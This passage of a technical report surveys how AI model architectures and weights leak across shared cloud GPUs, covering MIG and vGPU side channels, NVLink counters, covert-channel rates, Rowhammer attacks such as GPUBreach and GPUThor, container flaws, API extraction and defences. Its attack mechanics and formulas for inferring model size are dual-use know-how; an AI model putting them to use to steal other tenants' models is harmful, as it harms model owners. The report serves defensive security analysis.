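Researchers have not identified a neural network using the shared counters, the more novel discovery. They distinguished ten small computing programs with a score of 94.5%, but only after modifying them to keep their data in CPU-allocated memory. The counters record little activity from a model whose weights are in GPU memory.

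In another test, the researchers trained a classifier on recordings from CloudLab, a research facility, and tested it on recordings from Lambda, a commercial cloud with a different driver and CUDA version. It identified the right model 72% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. This matters to an owner because an attacker may not know exactly what software the victim's machine uses. *InferNet*'s best classifiers lost a similar amount of accuracy when the GPU changed, although the two experiments varied different things.

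The classifier in the two-provider test relied on the burst of activity while a model loads. A company that starts its service once and runs it for weeks produces only one such burst, so the spy has to be on the same chip at that moment or wait until the service restarts or adds another copy. Services that start and stop copies as demand changes are more exposed because they load the model more often.

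Each tenant had its own MIG instance and container, but the containers shared the host's driver. vGPU can give each tenant a separate driver, but NVIDIA doesn't support it on Arm-based machines such as the GH200. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suspect that with vGPU the delays might move to the host software that manages the vGPUs, but they haven't tested this. They also cite another attack, *MIGraine*, which they say works through page faults even when the MIG instances belong to separate vGPUs.

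NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but said it doesn't consider them a security issue, because the leak is coarse-grained and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink connection, because the tenants compete inside the driver and the migration hardware. They are right about this, since the attack worked in their experiments between partitions of one module.

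NVIDIA's first reason is stronger. The attack identifies a public model and estimates the length of its answers, but it doesn't recover a layer or a matrix size. This coarse signal is a modest leak for an owner with an original architecture, but it is enough for an attacker if the owner's secret is which public model the product uses.

### Virtual machines that take turns on one GPU

Virtual machines with time-sliced vGPUs take turns on the same SMs and caches. Jin, Guo and Zhang tested this arrangement in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (NDSS, February 2026). Their spy fills the last-level TLB with its own translations, waits for the victim to take a turn, and counts how many the victim displaced. They chose the TLB because the victim's turn is long enough to overwrite the data caches, which leaves little pattern to read there.

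The researchers ran the experiments on their own server with an NVIDIA A10, divided into three 8 GB shares to match a type of machine that Microsoft rents out. In one experiment, the victim played the video game Counter-Strike 2. The spy could tell whether the player was waiting in ambush and, with help from an accomplice in the game, at which of six spots on the map. In the other, the spy identified which of 100 websites the victim had opened, with an average accuracy of 91%. The researchers trained the website classifier on one virtual machine and tested it on another, which is a fairer test than many in this field.

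The experiments show that information crosses between virtual machines, but neither involved a neural network, so they don't show how much of that information would concern a model. Most turns lasted about two milliseconds, long enough for an A10 to read roughly 1.3 GB. That is several layers of any language model large enough to fill an 8 GB share, and the spy would get one reading for all of them together.

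The length of the turns could reveal more than the TLB. Jin and colleagues could measure from inside one virtual machine how long another machine's turns lasted. Under NVIDIA's default scheduling policy, best effort, the lengths varied noticeably, as they did on two public clouds. Kim and colleagues used this kind of variation to identify 20 image models on consumer cards. Their method may therefore also work between virtual machines, though nobody appears to have tried it on models there. Under NVIDIA's two other policies, equal share and fixed share, the turns were almost constant in length.

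NVIDIA decided that the TLB leak is not a bug and let the researchers publish. It told them that newer GPU architectures will isolate TLBs better.

### GPUs joined by NVLink

A tenant who rents a whole GPU doesn't compete with others for its SMs, caches or running time, but NVLink may still connect that GPU to other tenants' GPUs in the same server. *NVBleed* (Zhang et al.) examined these links on an NVIDIA DGX-1 server with eight P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s.

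A spy program can learn about traffic on a shared link by timing its own transfers, which slow down when another program is using the link, or by reading the link's performance counters. Some of these counters cover only the reader's own data, but others report the total for every program on the link. When the researchers rendered five frames in Blender, a 3D graphics program, the spy's totals showed five clear bursts.

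The strongest results came from programs running on different GPUs within one machine. The spy identified 18 applications, including deep learning models and physics simulations, with an F1 score of up to 97.78%. It also identified which of 50 characters Blender was drawing, with a score of 91.56%.

The researchers also found a leak between separate virtual machines on Google Cloud, which surprised them because the two machines never exchanged data. The spy again identified Blender characters, scoring above 88%. The researchers report no neural network test between virtual machines, so the 97.78% result doesn't apply to tenants who rent separate machines.

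The attack between virtual machines works only through the counters, but NVIDIA's restriction on them offers little protection. Clouds let customers choose their driver version, so the spy can install an older one without the restriction. The victim's driver doesn't matter, because the spy reads the counters on its own GPU.

For a large model, traffic between GPUs could reveal more than its name. Many companies split each layer across several GPUs, which then exchange their partial results twice per layer. Each exchange carries a list of d numbers for every token, so at 2 bytes per number the basic amount of data is

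2 × L × d × 2 = 4Ld bytes per token.

The model with 32 layers of width 4096 exchanges about 524,000 bytes per token, and the one with 128 layers of width 2048 exchanges twice as much. Total weight size cannot distinguish these two models, but the traffic can. An observer who also knows the number of parameters, 12Ld², can divide it by 12Ld to obtain the width and then work out the number of layers:

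d = 6.44 billion / (12 × 131,072) = 4096

L = 131,072 / 4096 = 32

This calculation works even with an average over a long period, so the observer doesn't have to see individual layers. It requires the number of tokens the service processed and an allowance for how the GPUs divide each exchange. The observer's counters must also cover traffic between the victim's own GPUs, and the tests between virtual machines don't establish that they do. *NVBleed* didn't attempt the calculation, but a company that splits an undisclosed model over several GPUs should treat link totals as confidential.

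The P100 and V100 date from 2016 and 2017. Zhang and colleagues left for later work both newer links and the NVSwitch chips that connect GPUs in current servers. An operator can partition the NVSwitch fabric so that tenants never share a link, which should prevent this kind of attack.

### What a planted program could send

Most of these studies first measured a covert channel to show how much information the shared component can carry under good conditions. The channel's speed also matters to an owner who runs software from many sources. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a malicious program hidden in a machine-learning framework that sends out the victim's model. Such a program would normally use the network, but an owner with a valuable model may have blocked that route.

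The table gives the time needed to send a 2.5-kilobyte description of an architecture and the 12.9 GB of weights in the transformer examples. These times don't include sending the extra data needed to correct errors.

| Shared part | Bits per second | Error rate | Time for the description | Time for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, within one machine | 70,590 | 4.8% | 0.3 seconds | 17 days |
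| Last-level TLB, on a commercial cloud | 31,360 | 0.2% | 0.6 seconds | 38 days |
| Migration counters on the GH200 | 15,500 | About 5% | 1.3 seconds | 77 days |
| Migration delays on the GH200 | 8,100 | 4% | 2.5 seconds | 147 days |
| Memory barriers on the H100 | 1,570, after allowing for errors | | 13 seconds | 2.1 years |

The channel that used migration delays worked in only about half of the runs. Even the slowest channel could carry a complete design before anyone was likely to notice. Sending the weights would take weeks at best, and the sender and receiver would have to stay on the same hardware throughout. Hardware partitions don't protect an owner from a library that already has access to the model.

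### Other accelerators

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips whose circuits the customer can configure, so a tenant can build a circuit that senses small changes in the chip's supply voltage. Tenants who share an FPGA also share its power supply. Because a neural network draws power in a different pattern for each kind of layer, researchers in laboratory experiments have used such sensors to work out the types and order of the layers in another tenant's network, along with some of their settings. These results come closer to reconstructing the model's architecture than any from the experiments on partitioned GPUs. But cloud companies generally rent each FPGA to one customer at a time, so the risk mainly concerns laboratories and enterprises that place several users' circuits on one chip.

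AMD's MI300X has a partitioning mode called CPX, which presents each of its eight compute chiplets as a separate device. The chiplets have their own L2 caches but share a larger cache and memory. Gu and colleagues had no AMD GPU to test, so they sent AMD their findings. AMD investigated and said it planned to advise customers to follow established practices against side channels, but it didn't tell the researchers whether the attack had worked. An owner can't tell from this whether CPX is safer than MIG.

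No published experiment appears to have tested whether one tenant can identify another's model on Google's TPUs or AWS's Trainium chips. Since customers normally rent whole chips, a leak would probably have to come through the host server or the links between chips. The lack of published attacks may simply reflect how few researchers have studied these chips, since anyone can buy an NVIDIA card but TPUs and Trainium are mostly available through their makers' clouds.

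### The studies compared

Much of the evidence comes from two groups of researchers. Zhenkai Zhang of Clemson University co-wrote *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, *Behind Bars* and the study of vGPUs. *PAGE404* and *NVBleed* share three authors.

| Study | What the tenants shared | Victims | Kind of result | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, *TunneLs for Bootlegging* | Last-level TLB across MIG instances, A30 and A100 | Six machine-learning frameworks | Identification of the framework, not the model | NVIDIA opened a ticket; it later said Hopper mitigates the leak |
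| *Veiled Pathways* | PCIe link across MIG instances | Work that moves a lot of data to and from the host | Covert channel and side channel | MIG doesn't promise to divide PCIe |
| Gu and colleagues | Effects of memory barriers across MIG instances, H100 and H200 | 20 small public language models | Identification | NVIDIA said Blackwell weakens the signal and gave no plan for Hopper; AMD planned general advice |
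| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Driver and migration counters across MIG instances, GH200 | The same 20 models through the driver; ten small computing programs through the counters | Identification | NVIDIA doesn't consider it a security issue |
| Jin and colleagues | Last-level TLB between virtual machines taking turns on an A10 | A video game and 100 websites | Identification of websites; no neural network tested | NVIDIA said it isn't a bug and promised better isolation in newer GPUs |
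| Zhang and colleagues, *NVBleed* | NVLink between GPUs, P100 and V100 | 18 applications within one machine; Blender characters between virtual machines | Identification | NVIDIA had already made counters restrictable, but a tenant can install an older driver |

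## Shared services, reported flaws and known thefts in deployed clouds

An attacker can use the side channels described so far only with access to the victim's GPU or one linked to it. The large clouds make that access difficult to get for the biggest models, because they rent out their most powerful GPUs whole and sell fractions mainly of smaller cards. The known leaks of model designs came through insiders, customers, a hacked messaging system and public interfaces. No public report appears to document a theft through a shared accelerator.

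### Which services share a GPU

AWS began renting out fractions of a GPU in July 2025. AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs* (2025) introduced a series whose smallest machine has one-eighth of an NVIDIA L4 and 3 GB of its memory. AWS doesn't say in the announcement who gets the rest of the GPU, but it's probably other customers, because AWS normally puts different customers' virtual machines on the same server unless they pay for dedicated hardware. AWS's *Amazon AppStream 2.0 adds support for fractional GPU instances* (2025), about its application-streaming service, promotes the same fractions as "shared GPU capacity".

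AWS's *Amazon EC2 G6 Instances* lists the fractional machines under "Fractional vGPU VMs". The L4 doesn't support MIG, so these vGPUs have to take turns on the chip. Jin and colleagues' spy recognised websites from another virtual machine under the same arrangement, but on an A10, not an L4. Cast AI, a company that manages cloud clusters, advises customers who need "hardware-level isolation between workloads" to choose a GPU with MIG instead, in its guide *Fractional GPUs (AWS)*.

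Microsoft's Azure rents out fractions of the A10. Google sells fractions of only one GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, according to Google Cloud's *Accelerator-optimized machines*, and divides it with NVIDIA's vGPU software. That card supports at most four MIG instances, so if the card is full, a tenant with one-eighth of it must take turns with at least one other tenant.

| Service | GPU | Fractions on sale | Memory in the largest fraction |
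|---|---|---|---|
| AWS G6f | L4 | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 12 GB |
| Azure NVads A10 v5 | A10 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 12 GB |
| Google Cloud G4 | RTX PRO 6000 | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 48 GB |

The transformer examples used earlier need 12.9 GB for their weights alone, so neither would fit in the largest AWS or Azure fraction without compression. Half of Google's card could hold a model of about 20 billion parameters at 16 bits each. Owners of large language models will therefore rarely share a GPU on these services, though owners of smaller models, such as those for speech or images, are more likely to.

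Google rents out all its other NVIDIA GPUs whole, from the old P4 to the GB300. AWS does the same with the H100 and H200, according to its *Accelerated computing Amazon EC2 instance types*. A customer who rents fewer GPUs than the server holds may still share the server with other customers. For its G4 machines, Google Cloud promises "path isolation between GPUs assigned to different VMs on the same physical machine". It describes this as a way to prevent the GPUs from communicating, which doesn't rule out a side channel. On an older type of Google machine, *NVBleed* detected signals between virtual machines that never exchanged data.

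A similar question applies to Google's largest systems. In its A4X series, one NVLink network joins 72 GPUs, which Google divides into 18 machines of four GPUs each. A customer who rents fewer than 18 machines should ask whether other customers use the same network and how Google partitions it.

Specialist GPU clouds vary more in how they share hardware. CoreWeave mostly rents out whole servers, while Vultr has sold fractions of GPUs. RunPod and Vast.ai give customers whole GPUs, but usually in containers that share the host's driver with other customers. Vast.ai is a marketplace for other people's machines, so a model owner may know little about the operator. Puzl Cloud placed two accounts on one A100 under MIG, so Zhang and colleagues could test their covert channel there.

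Serverless services start a customer's program on demand and choose which machine runs it. Google's Cloud Run attaches a whole GPU to each running copy of a program. Hugging Face's ZeroGPU lends GPUs to hosted demonstrations for the length of a request, and has offered either half or all of an H200. Even a whole GPU may pass from one customer to the next within minutes, so the service has to clear the GPU's memory in between.

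Providers say little about sharing a GPU between parties that don't trust each other. Google Cloud comes closest in its guide to running containers, where it says MIG provides "hardware isolation" but time slicing and MPS provide only "software-level isolation". It recommends time slicing where "full isolation and continuous GPU access might not be necessary", for example when several users are testing prototypes. The guide covers containers that one customer runs on its own GPUs, so it is more useful to an enterprise with several teams than to strangers in a public cloud. On GPUs shared through time slicing or MPS, Google's standard monitoring reports figures for the whole machine rather than for each container, so an administrator couldn't use them to tell which team was keeping the GPU busy.

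AWS can be much firmer about a specific flaw. In *CVE-2023-20593* (2023), a notice about a leak in AMD processors, AWS told customers that there was "no risk of cross-instance data access" because of how its hypervisor works. The notice covered two families of GPU machines, but it concerned a flaw in their CPUs and gave no assurance about timing on a shared GPU.

### The odds of landing beside a chosen victim

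An attacker who wants a particular company's model must first get onto the same physical hardware. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009), Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues tested how hard this was on ordinary AWS servers. They started virtual machines shortly after their victim did and landed on the same server about 40% of the time. AWS has changed a great deal since then.

*Everywhere All at Once* (2024), by Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, is more relevant to current serverless services. They studied how Google's Cloud Run assigns programs to servers and found a strategy that always put the attacker's program on the same server as at least one copy of the victim's. In three data centres, the attacker shared servers with 61% to 100% of the copies.

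Both studies were about CPU servers. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of GPUs, and the results may not apply to them, because clouds have far fewer GPUs and often run short. An attacker is more likely to land on the victim's machine by chance when the fleet is small, but a shortage makes it harder to rent enough machines to find the victim.

The number of copies also matters. Suppose a region has 1,000 GPUs that the operator rents out in fractions, and an attacker gets a share of 50 of them at random. The chance of meeting a victim with one copy is 5%. If the victim runs 20 copies on different GPUs, the chance of meeting at least one is

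1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Every copy of a model runs the same architecture, so an attacker needs to share a GPU with only one of them. A popular service runs more copies and is therefore easier to find than a small one, unless it is popular enough to fill whole GPUs.

The attacker also has to recognise the victim. If the victim offers a public service, the attacker could probably send it requests and check whether they show up in the timing, since the spy in *PolicySniff* detected only requests to a model on the same GPU as the spy.

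### What a copy of the memory reveals

A flaw that lets an attacker read GPU memory can expose the architecture and the weights together. The copied data has no labels, but Jain and colleagues argue that an attacker hardly needs them, because serving software stores the weights in large unbroken blocks, in a predictable order. The attacker can therefore work out from the data where each layer begins and what shape its matrices have.

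In the example with 32 layers of width 4096, a similar pattern of matrices repeats every 403 MB through 12.9 GB of weights. Dividing the total by the length of the pattern gives the number of layers, 32. Each layer has 12d² parameters of 2 bytes, so

d = √(403 million / 24) ≈ 4,100,

which points to 4096. Unlike the timing attacks, this doesn't depend on the design following the standard form, because the boundaries between matrices are visible too. The weights don't reveal the activation function, but the *GPUBreach* researchers found that the GPU keeps the code of its kernels in the same memory.

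Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) disclosed a smaller leak of this kind. Each compute unit in a GPU has a small amount of fast memory for temporary results, and some GPUs didn't clear it before another program used it. The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but the researchers didn't find it on NVIDIA's. On an AMD card, a query to a 7-billion-parameter language model leaked about 181 MB, enough for an attacker to reconstruct the model's answer.

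LeftoverLocals mainly threatened users' conversations. The leaked data could help an attacker recognise a public model, but Trail of Bits didn't reconstruct an unknown one.

Each vendor had to issue its own fix. Qualcomm patched some devices through new firmware. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that clears the leftover data and prevents programs from running on the GPU simultaneously, so operators who use it lose part of the benefit of sharing. Fixes also spread slowly. Debian's *CVE-2023-4969*, an entry in the Linux distribution's security tracker, lists the corrected AMD firmware in newer releases but marks two older ones as still vulnerable. For one of those, the maintainers set the flaw aside as minor.

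### Containers and hosting services

The security company Wiz has found several ways to reach other customers' data that don't involve the GPU's hardware. Two were in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to a GPU. Others were in services that run models uploaded by customers. These services have to run untrusted code because a model file or its container can include a program.

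| Product and date of disclosure | What an attacker could reach | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, September 2024 | The host's files, and through them other containers | Version 1.16.2; NVIDIA closed a remaining gap in 1.17.4 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, July 2025 | Administrator rights on the host | Version 1.17.8 |
| Hugging Face's inference service, April 2024 | The shared cluster, and potentially other customers' models | Hugging Face closed the route |
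| Replicate, May 2024 | Other customers' prompts and results, and potentially their private models | Replicate closed the route |
| SAP AI Core, July 2024 | Customers' files and cloud credentials | SAP fixed the flaws |
| Google's Vertex AI, November 2024 | Other fine-tuned models in the same project | Google fixed the flaws |

Palo Alto Networks reported the flaw in Vertex AI. Inside an enterprise, one team's malicious model could have copied the models of every other team in the project, but the flaw didn't give one customer access to another's models.

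Researchers found these flaws, and no thefts using them are known. They still deserve more of an owner's attention than most timing attacks, since they could expose a complete model without lengthy measurement. Renting a whole GPU doesn't prevent such attacks if the containers on the host or the service's internal systems are shared. Installing updates can prevent them, but only after someone has found the flaw.

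### GPUBreach

Repeatedly reading one row of cells in a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used it to corrupt the tables that determine which parts of a GPU's memory a program may reach. A program that started with only an ordinary user's rights gained access to all of the GPU's memory and then took control of the host.

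The researchers tested the attack against a language model running on the same GPU and copied roughly 16 GB of weights in about a minute and a half. At that speed, the 12.9 GB in the transformer examples would take about 70 seconds to copy, compared with 17 days over the fastest covert channel.

Lin and colleagues used the copy only to identify the model. They calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the share of zeros, and compared them with those of four public models. Retrained versions matched their originals with scores of at least 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. But the Mistral models also scored 0.94 against Llama 2, so a high score alone doesn't prove that two models are related. An attacker with the full weights could do much more than identify the model.

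The attack worked on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, with its error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra bits that let the chip repair small errors, but it takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. The researchers found two unnamed cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

Tenants are exposed when their programs take turns on such a card or share it through MPS. The attack doesn't work on vGPUs that take turns, because NVIDIA disables a memory feature there that the attack needs. AWS's fractional machines therefore appear to be safe from the published attack. The researchers didn't test MIG or confidential computing.

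The GPUBreach team produced real bit flips on only one GPU model. It saw none on an L4 and a laptop GPU, and had to simulate them there to test the last part of the attack. These results don't support one of the researchers' warning, in the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*, that GPUBreach "affects every GPU user".

The researchers told NVIDIA in November 2025, and later Google, AWS and Microsoft. NVIDIA said it might update its security notice. Google paid a $600 reward. *GPUBreach*, from heise online, contrasts this with payments of up to $43,000 for serious flaws in the Chrome browser and takes it as a sign that Google wasn't very worried. That may be because Google's current list of cloud GPUs doesn't include the A6000.

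### GPUThor

Enabling ECC stopped GPUBreach. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) recounts that NVIDIA had recommended ECC since July 2025, when it cited the Toronto team's finding that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". In August 2026, researchers from the same laboratory showed that ECC isn't enough to prevent Rowhammer attacks.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with ECC off. Earlier attacks on GPUs caused at most 758. The higher rate matters because this kind of ECC repairs one wrong bit in a small block and detects two, but three can look like a different error and lead it to "repair" the data wrongly. With enough flips, some blocks will contain two or three.

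The researchers then took over a host through an A6000 with ECC on. They needed about four days to find suitable weak spots in the card's memory and less than two minutes for the takeover. In all but one of the usable cases, the GPU detected the error and shut down within 10 milliseconds. This left little time to copy a model but was long enough to take control of a host that didn't restrict the GPU's access to its memory, and the attacker kept control after the GPU stopped. The one undetected error let the attack succeed even on a host with such restrictions.

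The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover works on all four cards with ECC on, but the researchers demonstrated this only on the A6000. They had rented the other three from a cloud that didn't let customers turn ECC on, so its customers couldn't have followed NVIDIA's advice to use it. The test with ECC on also had no other tenants, which made the memory layout more predictable. Nobody has yet shown GPUThor copying another tenant's model from a card with ECC on.

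The researchers' attack caused no bit flips on the cards they tested that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type in the A100, H100 and newer GPUs that clouds use for large models. They warn that the A100's ECC has the same weakness, so three flips in one block could defeat it too, but an attacker would first have to cause them.

Whether the A10 is vulnerable is a more pressing question, because it has the same memory type and generation as the four vulnerable cards and Azure rents it out in fractions. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for researchers in the United States, warned its members that their shared machines had included A10s, but noted that NVIDIA hadn't confirmed the card as vulnerable. Azure's tenants probably have some protection because their vGPUs take turns running on the card.

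| | GPUBreach | GPUThor |
|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2026 | August 2026 |
| GPUs with bit flips | RTX A6000 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 |
| Takeover with ECC on | No | Yes, on the A6000 |
| Copied another program's model | Yes, with ECC off | Not tested |
| Remedy | Switch on ECC | No complete fix for existing cards |

NVIDIA published new guidance on 21 August. According to OSG's summary, operators should watch for memory errors, review how they share GPUs, and combine ECC with an IOMMU, which limits the host memory a GPU can reach. A driver update alone doesn't solve the problem.

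An IOMMU protects the host, but a model in use sits in the GPU's own memory, so the useful advice for a model owner is to review how GPUs are shared. The researchers recommend not sharing a vulnerable GPU between tenants who don't trust each other. The Next Web points out that this would make rented GPUs more expensive. The researchers planned to release their code on 15 November, so operators should assume that other people can now repeat the attack.

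### How designs have leaked in practice

The best-documented theft from an AI company was by an employee. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Ding had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account in 2022 and 2023. The secrets concerned Google's TPUs, its GPU systems and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, rather than the architecture of a model. An attacker could not have obtained most of this material through a side channel on a GPU.

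Disputes often arise when employees change jobs. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly copying confidential material about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. This is the closest known case to a stolen architecture, but the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

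Designs also reach the press. In July 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it described as the architecture of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It reported about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 expert subnetworks. OpenAI never confirmed these figures. If they are right, the article revealed more about an undisclosed language model than any experiment on a shared GPU has.

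Customers and partners can also leak a model. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online without the company's permission. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had released it. Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, after Meta gave the weights to selected researchers. Meta had already published the architecture, so the leak exposed only the weights.

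### What public interfaces have revealed

Anyone with an account can try to learn about a model from its answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this with models OpenAI was selling. A language model's last step turns a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width, into a score for every word fragment in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries, but the scores can vary in only d independent ways. Someone who collects enough scores can count those ways and learn the width exactly.

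The researchers found the widths of two older OpenAI models (1,024 and 2,048) and recovered their final matrices for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but withheld it at OpenAI's request. The method didn't reveal the number of layers or anything else inside the models.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, which made the necessary scores much harder to collect. The 2026 attack by Ellis and colleagues had to use the more limited output that services now provide, and could cost more than $200,000 for a large model. The two attacks aren't directly comparable, but the difference in cost suggests that changing an interface can protect a design better than keeping secret the hardware it runs on.

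Many rivals may not need the design. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models as training material. This practice, called distillation, copies a model's abilities into a different architecture without revealing the original one.

### Thefts through shared accelerators

Searches of court cases, security notices and press reports found no theft of a model through a shared accelerator. The lack of cases fits the technical evidence. The largest models rarely share a GPU with other customers' workloads, the side channels mostly identify models that are already public, and a thief has easier options.

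A timing attack would leave little trace, because it looks like ordinary work and operators don't normally record individual kernels. Rowhammer attacks are easier to detect because they can cause memory errors and force the GPU to reset, but an operator has to be watching for those signs.

A stolen architecture is also harder to recognise than stolen weights. Copied weights match the original number for number, but a rival who learned only the design would train new weights, and any resemblance between the designs could equally come from a published paper, a former employee or independent discovery. The absence of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has openly reused weights stolen this way, but much weaker evidence that no co-tenant has learned something about a neighbour's design.

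## Tests of the defences open to chip makers and operators

An operator can give each tenant exclusive use of a GPU, or let tenants share one and try to hide the signals that pass between them. Exclusive use works better, and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode appears to require it. Researchers have measured the overhead of some defences in great detail, but they have seldom attacked a neural network while a defence was running, so evidence of how well each defence works is limited.

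### Slower and coarser readings

Naghibijouybari and colleagues tested two ways to make GPU memory readings less useful to an attacker without removing access to them. Their spy program had identified websites by monitoring the amount of free GPU memory. One defence limited how often the program could query that figure, and the other rounded memory use up to a multiple of a fixed size. They retrained their classifier with each defence in place, as a determined attacker would, and tested it on 50 websites.

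Slowing the readings didn't help enough. Even under a severe rate limit, the classifier was right about 40% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. Rounding the readings to 8 MB reduced its accuracy to about 7%. Combining 4 MB rounding with a rate limit brought it down to almost 4%.

Rounding worked because most of the browser's allocations were only 128 KB. A language model's are far larger. The matrices in the earlier 32-layer transformer take up 32, 96 and 128 MB (in binary units). These are all multiples of 8 MB, so the same rounding wouldn't change them. An operator would have to round to several hundred megabytes to conceal a single matrix, and the approximate size of the whole model would still be visible.

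An observer who relies on averages, such as the typical use of memory bandwidth, also loses little when readings slow down.

The researchers then measured how fast a planted program could signal to a partner by allocating memory. Limiting the partner to two readings per second cut the rate from about 4,000 bits per second to 2. At that speed, a 2.5-kilobyte description of an architecture takes nearly three hours to send instead of five seconds, a delay that would do little to stop a thief.

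Naghibijouybari and colleagues expected similar limits to work on performance counters but didn't test them. NVIDIA restricted the counters to administrators instead.

### Turns of equal length

The timing attack on time-sliced GPUs works because a program's turn ends early when the program runs out of work. Kim and colleagues suggest giving every program turns of the same length, so that a spy always measures the same delay. They propose doing this with NVIDIA's GPU Operator, an add-on for Kubernetes, which many companies use to run containers on a cluster. The GPU Operator divides access to a GPU into units called replicas, and each application would get the same number of them.

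They didn't test this, and NVIDIA's guide to time slicing in Kubernetes gives some reason to doubt it. The guide warns that requesting more replicas doesn't bring a proportional share of computing power, so a replica may be a place in the queue rather than a fixed length of time.

The evidence is better for virtual machines, where Jin and colleagues found turns of almost constant length under two of NVIDIA's vGPU policies. Nobody appears to have tried to identify a model under those policies.

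Kim and colleagues also point to NVIDIA's software for cars, which offers three limits on the length of a program's turn, depending on its priority. An operator who suspected an attack could switch between such limits to disrupt a spy program timed to the usual 2.1 milliseconds. Given time, the attacker could presumably measure the new limit and restart the attack.

Equal turns waste GPU time. If a model has half a millisecond of work in a 2.1-millisecond turn, the GPU sits idle for 76% of that turn. Equal turns also don't prevent a victim from leaving data in the caches or pushing data out of them, so a spy could still look for those changes.

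### Hardware partitions

Tenants in separate MIG instances run at the same time, so a spy in one instance has no turns to measure in another. Kim and colleagues recommend MIG, provided the operator keeps the spy out of the victim's instance. If the operator lets several virtual machines take turns within one MIG instance, the original problem returns on a smaller scale.

For tenants who don't trust each other, MIG is clearly better than time slicing. But spy programs have identified models across partitions, so MIG isn't enough for an owner who needs to keep secret which public model their product uses.

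MIG can also leave some capacity unused because its instances come in fixed sizes. On an H100 with 80 GB, memory comes in units of about 10 GB, so a model with 12.9 GB of weights needs a 20 GB instance even if it has few users and little working data.

### The price of a whole GPU

If an operator gives each tenant a whole GPU, tenants no longer compete for resources inside the chip, and the spy in *PolicySniff* detected nothing from the server's other GPU. Signals can still cross NVLink, the PCIe bus and the host's memory. Giving each tenant a whole server stops tenants from sharing those parts too, but it does not protect against the operator or a malicious program that the owner has installed.

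The extra cost depends on how much of the GPU the model uses. Suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour and a tenant's model uses 30% of it. The tenant pays $2.10 an hour for the idle 70%, or about $18,400 a year.

| Arrangement | Share of a GPU the tenant pays for | Price per hour | Price per hour of GPU work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal sharing, with no waste | 30% | $0.90 | $3.00 |
| MIG instance with three sevenths of the GPU | 43% | $1.29 | $4.29 |
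| Whole GPU | 100% | $3.00 | $10.00 |
| Whole server with eight GPUs | 800% | $24.00 | $80.00 |

The tenant needs three sevenths of the GPU under MIG because two sevenths (28.6%) is too little. MIG costs this tenant the least of the arrangements a provider could sell. A whole GPU costs more than twice as much, and an owner has to decide whether protecting the architecture is worth the difference.

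An owner whose model keeps a GPU 90% busy pays very little for exclusive use, so the cost falls mainly on owners of small services and of models still in development. They can recover some of it by using the idle time for their own less urgent work, such as testing new versions. Inside an enterprise, another trusted team could use that time.

### How confidential computing works

Renting a whole GPU still leaves the operator able to read the model. Confidential computing closes the GPU to the operator too. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the process, which goes roughly as follows:

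1. The operator switches the mode on and resets the GPU. The server's CPU needs matching technology, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the operator can't read it.
2. The GPU starts up, running only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
3. The driver inside the owner's virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret key for their messages.
4. The GPU proves what it is and what firmware it runs, a step called attestation.
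5. The owner's programs run, with encryption on the link between the CPU and the GPU.
6. Before the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU clears its state. The keys disappear with it.

For attestation, the GPU signs a report with a key unique to that chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University write in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of the H100, that the manufacturer burns the key into the chip and only one of its security processors can read it. The model's owner compares the report with the expected values before trusting the machine. According to NVIDIA, this check normally happens once, at startup, and the owner can then send in secrets such as the model's decryption key.

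Attestation protects only owners who carry it out. NVIDIA (2025) notes that the driver blocks work until a ready flag is set, but a user can set that flag by hand without verifying anything. NVIDIA therefore advises users to attest the GPU first and to repeat the check regularly.

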